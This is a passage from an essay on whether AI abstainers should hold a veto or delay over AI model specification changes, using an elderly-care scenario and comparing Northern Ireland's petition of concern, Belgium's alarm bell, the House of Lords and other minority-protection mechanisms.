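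An absolute veto would let the abstainers, who are 5% of the population, block a change even if the other 95%, who use AI, all approved of it. If the abstainers decide by majority among themselves, slightly more than 2.5 million people would be enough to block it.

### Why vetoes favour the status quo

In 1952 the mathematician Kenneth May proved that majority rule is the only rule for choosing between two options that always gives a result (possibly a tie), treats all voters alike, treats both options alike, and lets one changed vote break a tie. A two-thirds rule treats all voters alike but favors the existing specification, since slightly more than a third of the votes is enough to keep it.

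In *Counting the Many* (2014), the political theorist Melissa Schwartzberg criticises supermajority rules partly because they give more weight to people who defend the status quo than to people who want to change it. She thinks institutions can often get the caution they want from slower procedures that still end in a majority vote. Her argument favours the first two powers over the last two.

The political scientist George Tsebelis explains the bias by counting "veto players", the people or groups who must agree to a change. In Schwartz's summary of the idea (*Petitions of Concern*, 2014), each additional veto player with a different outlook tends to shrink the set of changes everyone will accept.

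Suppose a scale from 0 to 10 measures how readily a model recommends AI care. The typical user wants 7, the typical abstainer wants 3, and each group accepts any change that brings the model closer to what it wants. If $q$ is the present setting, the changes that can pass are all the settings $x$ for which

$$|x-7|<|q-7| \quad\text{and}\quad |x-3|<|q-3|.$$

If the present setting is 2, users would accept anything above 2, but abstainers would accept only settings between 2 and 4, so the model can become only slightly more favourable to AI care. If the present setting is anywhere from 3 to 7, no change can pass, because any change would make one of the groups worse off.

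### What the status quo is once people use AI

The same arithmetic can work against the abstainers. If the developer had released its model at 6 before the law existed, the abstainers' veto could not bring it down to 3, and users who were happy with 6 would not need their consent. If the first specification had allowed models to recommend AI care, a two-thirds rule would keep that permission in place even if 53.5% of the country later opposed it. Developers would therefore have a reason to release their products before anyone could object.

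Keeping a specification unchanged also doesn't stop AI from influencing people. Daniel's writing assistant would keep suggesting slanted sentences throughout a delay. A model barred from recommending companions still answers questions from worried sons and daughters, and some of them may take the lack of a recommendation as a warning.

Models' behaviour can also change without any edit to the specification. Developers replace their models often, and two models trained on the same specification can give different advice. If the rise from 20% to 60% in the audit imagined earlier happened without anyone editing a specification, a veto over edits would not have prevented it.

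The law could instead freeze the models' behaviour by holding the share of answers that recommend a companion at 20%. But then the models would have the same fault as Daniel's assistant, because they would recommend companions just as often no matter how good or bad the companions became.

A better response might be to let the abstainers reopen existing rules as well as hold up new ones. They could demand a simple-majority vote on whether a model already in use should keep recommending AI care. This would reduce the advantage of moving first, but also give the abstainers more influence over what the country spends its time on.

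### The case for delay

The best argument for delay is that it allows time for an inquiry before a change that would be hard to reverse. A developer can restore an old sentence in its specification within a day, but it can't bring back the human staff whom care homes dismissed in the meantime, and people like Mei may have grown attached to their companions. If the model's recommendations also raise support for AI care, a later vote may approve the change partly because it has already happened.

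Whether to wait depends on what a mistake would cost. Let $p$ be the chance that the change is a mistake caused by undue influence, $d$ the chance that an inquiry would discover this in time, $L$ the loss from a mistake that nobody can undo, and $c$ the cost of postponing a good change. Delay is worthwhile if

$$p\,d\,L>(1-p)\,c.$$

Suppose $p$ is 30% and $d$ is 60%, which matches the six distorted questions out of ten that the statistics office found in the earlier example. If a permanent mistake would cost 100 units, delay is worthwhile as long as postponing a good change costs less than about 26. If people could easily undo the mistake, so that it cost only 10, the limit would fall to about 2.6. (The formula leaves out the chance that the inquiry wrongly discredits a good change, which would lower both limits.)

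A delay may also help because much of the effect of a single persuasive conversation fades within months, though Daniel uses his assistant every week, which may renew the effect. The delay would help more if the developer had to remove any slant that investigators found and the country then waited some months before voting again.

The argument doesn't support an absolute veto, because a permanent block would leave nothing for the inquiry to decide. It also gives abstainers no special role, since an alarm from the statistics office could start the same delay automatically.

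### Northern Ireland's petition of concern

Northern Ireland has given minorities a stronger power for more than 25 years. The 1998 Good Friday Agreement, which largely ended three decades of conflict, required unionists (who want to stay in the United Kingdom) and nationalists (who want a united Ireland) to share power. It included the *petition of concern* to prevent either community from imposing its wishes on the other by outvoting it.

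If 30 members of the Northern Ireland Assembly sign a petition against a proposal, it needs more than an ordinary majority to pass. Schwartz explains that it needs either an overall majority that includes majorities of both unionists and nationalists, or 60% overall with at least 40% of each community. The Assembly had 108 members until 2017, so 28% of them could trigger the rule. It now has 90, so it takes a third.

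Members used the petition seven times between 1999 and 2002. In the 2011–2016 term, they used it 115 times on 31 bills and motions, according to The Detail's *Stormont's petition of concern used 115 times in five years*. The petitions covered far fewer subjects than their number suggests because members could table a separate one against each amendment to a bill, and 84% of them concerned just 14 pieces of legislation. *The Use and Abuse of Veto Rights in Power-Sharing Systems* (McCulloch, 2017) gives slightly different totals of 118 petitions and 33 issues.

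Some petitions had little to do with protecting a community. In November 2015 the Assembly voted 53 to 52 for same-sex marriage, but the Democratic Unionist Party (DUP), the largest unionist party, blocked the motion with a petition. The DUP also used petitions against 47 amendments to a welfare reform bill. Sinn Féin and the SDLP, the two main nationalist parties, then used a petition to stop the bill itself. The Detail reports that the Assembly's standards commissioner had found five members guilty of misconduct since 2012, and that fellow members had used petitions to block any sanction against three of them.

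How serious the misuse looks depends on whether one counts issues or petitions. McCulloch sorted the issues from that term and judged that about 70% touched on a community's vital interests, such as flags, culture or education. Another 12% concerned equality for other groups, and 18% looked partisan or ideological. But the political scientist Jon Tonge told MPs that parties had used the veto most often on welfare reform, according to Hansard's *Northern Ireland (Ministers, Elections and Petitions of Concern) Bill (First sitting) Debate* (2021). Both can be right, because a single welfare bill produced dozens of petitions.

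The petition doesn't seem to have paralysed the Assembly. Schwartz found that the Assembly had passed 86 laws since 2007, only 15 fewer than the Scottish Parliament, which had wider powers and no such veto. He adds that nobody can know how many proposals members held back because they expected a petition.

### How a protective power came to serve other ends

The petition needed 30 signatures, but members didn't have to say which interest of their community a proposal threatened, and McCulloch found that they rarely did so in debates. A party that merely disliked a policy could use the petition as easily as a community that felt threatened.

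Election results then turned a safeguard for a community into, in practice, a veto for one party, although the rule itself had not changed. Between 1999 and 2002 no party had 30 members, so none could petition alone. From 2007 the DUP had enough members to do so, and in the 2011–2016 term it tabled 82 of the 115 petitions without any other party.

Even a petition on a suitable subject can serve a different purpose. On 24 November 2026, the Assembly voted on a bill that would have made the education department draw up a workforce plan for Irish-language schools. Tuairisc.ie's *Bille Gaelscolaíochta Shinn Féin caite i dtraipisí i ndiaidh vóta i Stormont* reports that 43 of the 73 members present supported the bill, but a DUP petition blocked it. The education minister, Paul Givan of the DUP, had defended the petition by saying he was already doing the work the bill required, according to *Projektligji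 për shkollat në gjuhën irlandeze pritet të bjerë në Stormont*, an Albanian news report relaying the BBC.

Almost anyone would count language and education as vital interests. Yet the bill was about schools that mostly matter to the other community, and Givan's reason was that the bill was unnecessary. A veto limited to "AI and elderly care" would have the same weakness. It would cover an abstainer who wants human staff in her own care home, but also one who wants to stop Mei from choosing a companion for her father, even though only the first is protecting herself.

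### The reforms and how they stood in 2026

In January 2020 the parties agreed to use the petition only as a last resort. *The First Report on the Use of the Petition of Concern Mechanism* (Northern Ireland Office, 2020) lists the reforms they accepted. Each petition would need signatures from members of at least two parties and a statement of its grounds. Fourteen days would pass before the vote. Members would no longer be able to use petitions to block misconduct motions, motions with no legal effect, or a bill at its second stage, the debate on its general principles. In 2022 the UK Parliament passed a law to implement the reforms.

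CAJ (2021), a human rights organisation in Belfast, noted that nobody tabled a petition in the year after the deal. But it pointed to other vetoes, which ministers could use inside the power-sharing government. Limiting one veto may just move disputes to another.

The Northern Ireland Assembly was slow to adapt its rules. According to the SDLP's *O'Toole* (2026), in January 2026 the Assembly still had no standing orders for the reforms and had accepted a petition against a non-binding motion on observer status in the EU. The SDLP was in opposition and called this an abuse of power, but minutes from the Assembly's *Committee on Procedures* confirm that the committee was still working on the missing rules.

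A more serious test came in June, when three parties proposed raising the age of criminal responsibility from 10 to 14. *Unionists have begun to think of themselves as a minority* (Emerson, 2026) reports that three unionist parties blocked the plan. By then the DUP could no longer bring a petition alone. A news aggregator's summary, Head Topics' *Unionist Veto Blocks Plan to Raise Minimum Age of Criminal Responsibility*, says that four signatures from the Ulster Unionist Party made the petition valid. That party's leader argued that the amendment was badly drafted and belonged in a separate bill. This may have been a good reason to vote against the amendment, but it has no obvious connection with protecting unionists. So the two-party rule made the DUP find an ally, but it did not restore the petition's purpose.

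The Northern Ireland Assembly's *Assembly Committee on Procedures Brings Forward New Procedures on Petitions of Concern* announced in November 2026 that the committee had finally sent four draft standing orders to the Assembly. One contains an optional paragraph that would allow a statement to accompany a petition, which seems weaker than the duty to give grounds that the parties accepted in 2020. The drafts need cross-community support, so either community can reject limits on its own veto. A country that gave abstainers a veto should not let them use it to block the veto's repeal.

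### Weaker powers and their records

Belgium has a gentler procedure called the alarm bell. If three-quarters of the members of one language group in parliament declare that a bill could gravely damage relations between the communities, parliament suspends the bill and the cabinet has 30 days to recommend a solution, after which parliament decides. In 2017, McCulloch counted only two uses.

The high threshold and the weak effect probably help explain this, but the rest of the Belgian system may too. The cabinet has equal numbers of French-speaking and Dutch-speaking ministers (apart from the prime minister), so the groups can usually settle disputes before anyone uses the alarm. Abstainers would have no such share in a developer's management, so they might use an alarm more often. In the elderly-care case, exactly three-quarters of them oppose the change, so they could just reach the Belgian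 threshold.

Britain's unelected House of Lords lost its veto over most legislation in 1911. Since 1949 it has been able to delay most bills by about a year. If the elected House of Commons passes the same bill again in the next session, the bill can become law without the Lords' agreement. By 2004 only seven Acts had become law this way, the most recent a ban on hunting with dogs.

The Lords have more influence than the seven acts passed without their consent suggest, because governments often accept changes to a bill rather than lose a year. A delay can also turn into a block. The Lords twice rejected a bill for Irish self-government that the Commons first passed in 1913. It became law in September 1914, just after the First World War began, but Parliament suspended it at once and it never took effect. AI developers move much faster than parliaments, so a model could be replaced before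 even a six-month delay ended.

The House of Lords keeps an absolute veto over one kind of bill, a bill to extend the life of a parliament beyond five years. A majority that passed such a bill would be taking away the voters' chance to correct it. The nearest equivalent for AI might be a change that stopped anyone from examining how models influence people. But voters could give a court the power to veto such a change, since judging it requires no special insight into life without AI.

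Israel's Commission for Future Generations lasted a single term, from 2001 to 2006. It could examine any bill for harm to future generations, and it could delay a bill because it had a right to enough time to prepare an opinion. The Foundation for Democracy and Sustainable Development's *Knesset Commission for Future Generations* (2017) calls this power of delay perhaps the commission's most significant. The only commissioner said he rarely used it, and only informally behind the scenes, because a delay risked angering every side.

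The foundation quotes a study by the Israeli parliament's research centre on why the commission ended. Members of parliament objected to its cost and felt it had too much authority to interfere in their work. Its influence over timing probably contributed to that feeling, but the study doesn't separate timing from the commission's other powers. One member complained that the commission had failed to distinguish giving facts from deciding what was morally good or bad. An abstainers' council could face the same complaint even if it never delayed anything.

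### Costs that fall on other people

The political scientist Arend Lijphart expected minorities to use vetoes sparingly. In a passage McCulloch quotes, he reasons that a group which vetoes too often will suffer when others do the same, and that every group has reason to fear deadlock. The welfare dispute in Northern Ireland shows that this restraint can fail even when both sides have a veto.

It would be weaker still for abstainers. AI users would have no veto to use in return. If abstainers block AI care, most of the families that go without a companion are not their own. Abstainers bear some of the cost, for instance through taxes that pay for human carers, but they give up nothing they had intended to use.

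A country could give the abstainers only two delays a year. If they used one against AI care, they would have one left for everything else, which would encourage them to save their delays for serious cases. But they might use a leftover delay at the end of the year because it would otherwise expire.

### Joining the abstainers to gain their power

A veto would also give people a new reason to abstain. Among abstainers, 3.75 million oppose AI care and 1.25 million approve, so the group's majority would reverse if slightly more than 2.5 million users who approve became abstainers. That is under 5% of the users who approve. If a question split the abstainers evenly, a few thousand newcomers could decide it for the whole country.

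The threshold for a block affects which side benefits. Opposition to AI care among abstainers stands at exactly 75%, so if three-quarters of them had to agree to a block, the first newcomers who approve of AI care could prevent one. If 28% could trigger a block, as in Northern Ireland before 2017, newcomers could hardly prevent it, but any organised faction of 1.4 million abstainers could start one.

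Having to give up AI should deter many supporters of AI companions from joining the abstainers, but they could falsely claim to have given it up. Few people would accept the monitoring that Zhao and colleagues used in their two-week experiment if it covered millions of people for years. People who gave up AI for strategic reasons would also spoil the comparison between abstainers and users, since many would have used AI until recently.

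Requiring people to abstain for five years before they take part would discourage most opportunists, but it would also exclude anyone who gave up AI last year for good reasons. It would work better to choose the decision-makers by lot from all adults and ask them to abstain, because nobody could join by choice. But the power would then belong to a kind of jury, and people who had always abstained would have no special claim to it.

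Outsiders could influence the group without joining it. A chain of care homes that competes with AI companions could pay for the abstainers' campaigns. So could an AI company that liked its present specification and wanted to stop a change that would help its rivals. Persuading five million people costs less than persuading 100 million, and persuading a council of 24 costs even less. Abstaining from AI wouldn't protect the group from newspapers, donations or chatbot-written leaflets. Publishing all donations and replacing the council often would make capture harder, though neither would have stopped the DUP, which gained its power openly by winning elections.

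### Testing the safeguards

The most obvious safeguard is to limit the veto to a few subjects. Cyprus tried this in its 1960 constitution, which required separate Greek and Turkish majorities for laws on elections, municipalities and taxes. According to Schwartz, Turkish Cypriot members blocked new tax laws in 1961 to put pressure on the government, which they believed was too slow to fill the public-service jobs reserved for their community. The Greek Cypriot president applied the old tax laws anyway, and the system later collapsed amid violence. Abstainers with a veto over AI care could similarly withhold approval until a developer gave way on something else.

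A narrow list may also omit issues that turn out to matter. McCulloch gives the example of a road scheme in Northern Ireland that took on a national meaning because it would link Derry more closely to Dublin. Few people drawing up a list ten years ago would have included AI companions for the elderly.

The country could instead require proof of undue influence before anyone can block a decision. The Good Friday Agreement let the Assembly appoint a special committee to report on whether a proposal met equality and human rights requirements (CAJ, 2018). But the committee was optional, and when the Assembly reviewed the petition in 2014, the parties couldn't agree whether such a committee should examine petitions.

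Bosnia has a stricter system. Representatives of any of its three main peoples can declare a proposal destructive of their people's vital interests, but if the others object and a joint commission fails to agree within five days, the constitutional court decides. McCulloch counts nine issues that reached the court between 1996 and 2013, and the court found a vital interest at risk in only four. Schwartz suggests that the prospect of review may help explain why the groups seldom use this veto.

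How easily the abstainers could delay or block a decision then depends on the standard of proof. Schwartz notes that if a petition of concern had to show a likely breach of the European Convention on Human Rights, almost none of the past petitions would have succeeded, while a vague duty to promote equal opportunity could justify almost any of them. Whoever applied a test of "undue influence" could make it as strict or as loose as they wanted.

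Requiring proof would still prevent many mistakes. With the statistics office's error rates from the earlier example, a rule that blocked decisions after every alarm would block wrongly nine times, while a rule that required a published finding would block wrongly once. But a delay is most useful before anyone has proof. The law could allow a few weeks' delay after an alarm and several more months only if investigators found a slanted system. Once they had found one, voters would have their own reason to reconsider, and an absolute veto would add little except the power to overrule them if they still approved the decision.

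A majority override would remove that power by letting the country adopt the change with an ordinary vote after the delay, much as the Commons can overrule the Lords. The main drawback is that the override could fail to correct the majority's values if AI had distorted them. Raising the threshold for the override would only bring back the supermajority problem, since the 53.5 million supporters would lose again at 60%.

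Finally, every delay needs an expiry date that nobody can extend by starting another delay. Two of the four draft rules in Northern Ireland are meant to stop members from stringing together 14-day waits by filing several petitions. A developer could also try to escape a delay by changing one word of a proposal, so the rule would have to cover proposals that are substantially the same.

With all four safeguards in place, the elderly-care vote would go roughly as follows. An alarm or a request from three-quarters of the abstainers would delay the change for a few weeks. If investigators found a slant, the developer would remove it and the country would vote again six months later. If 53.5% still approved, the models could start recommending companions, and the abstainers could not delay the same change again.
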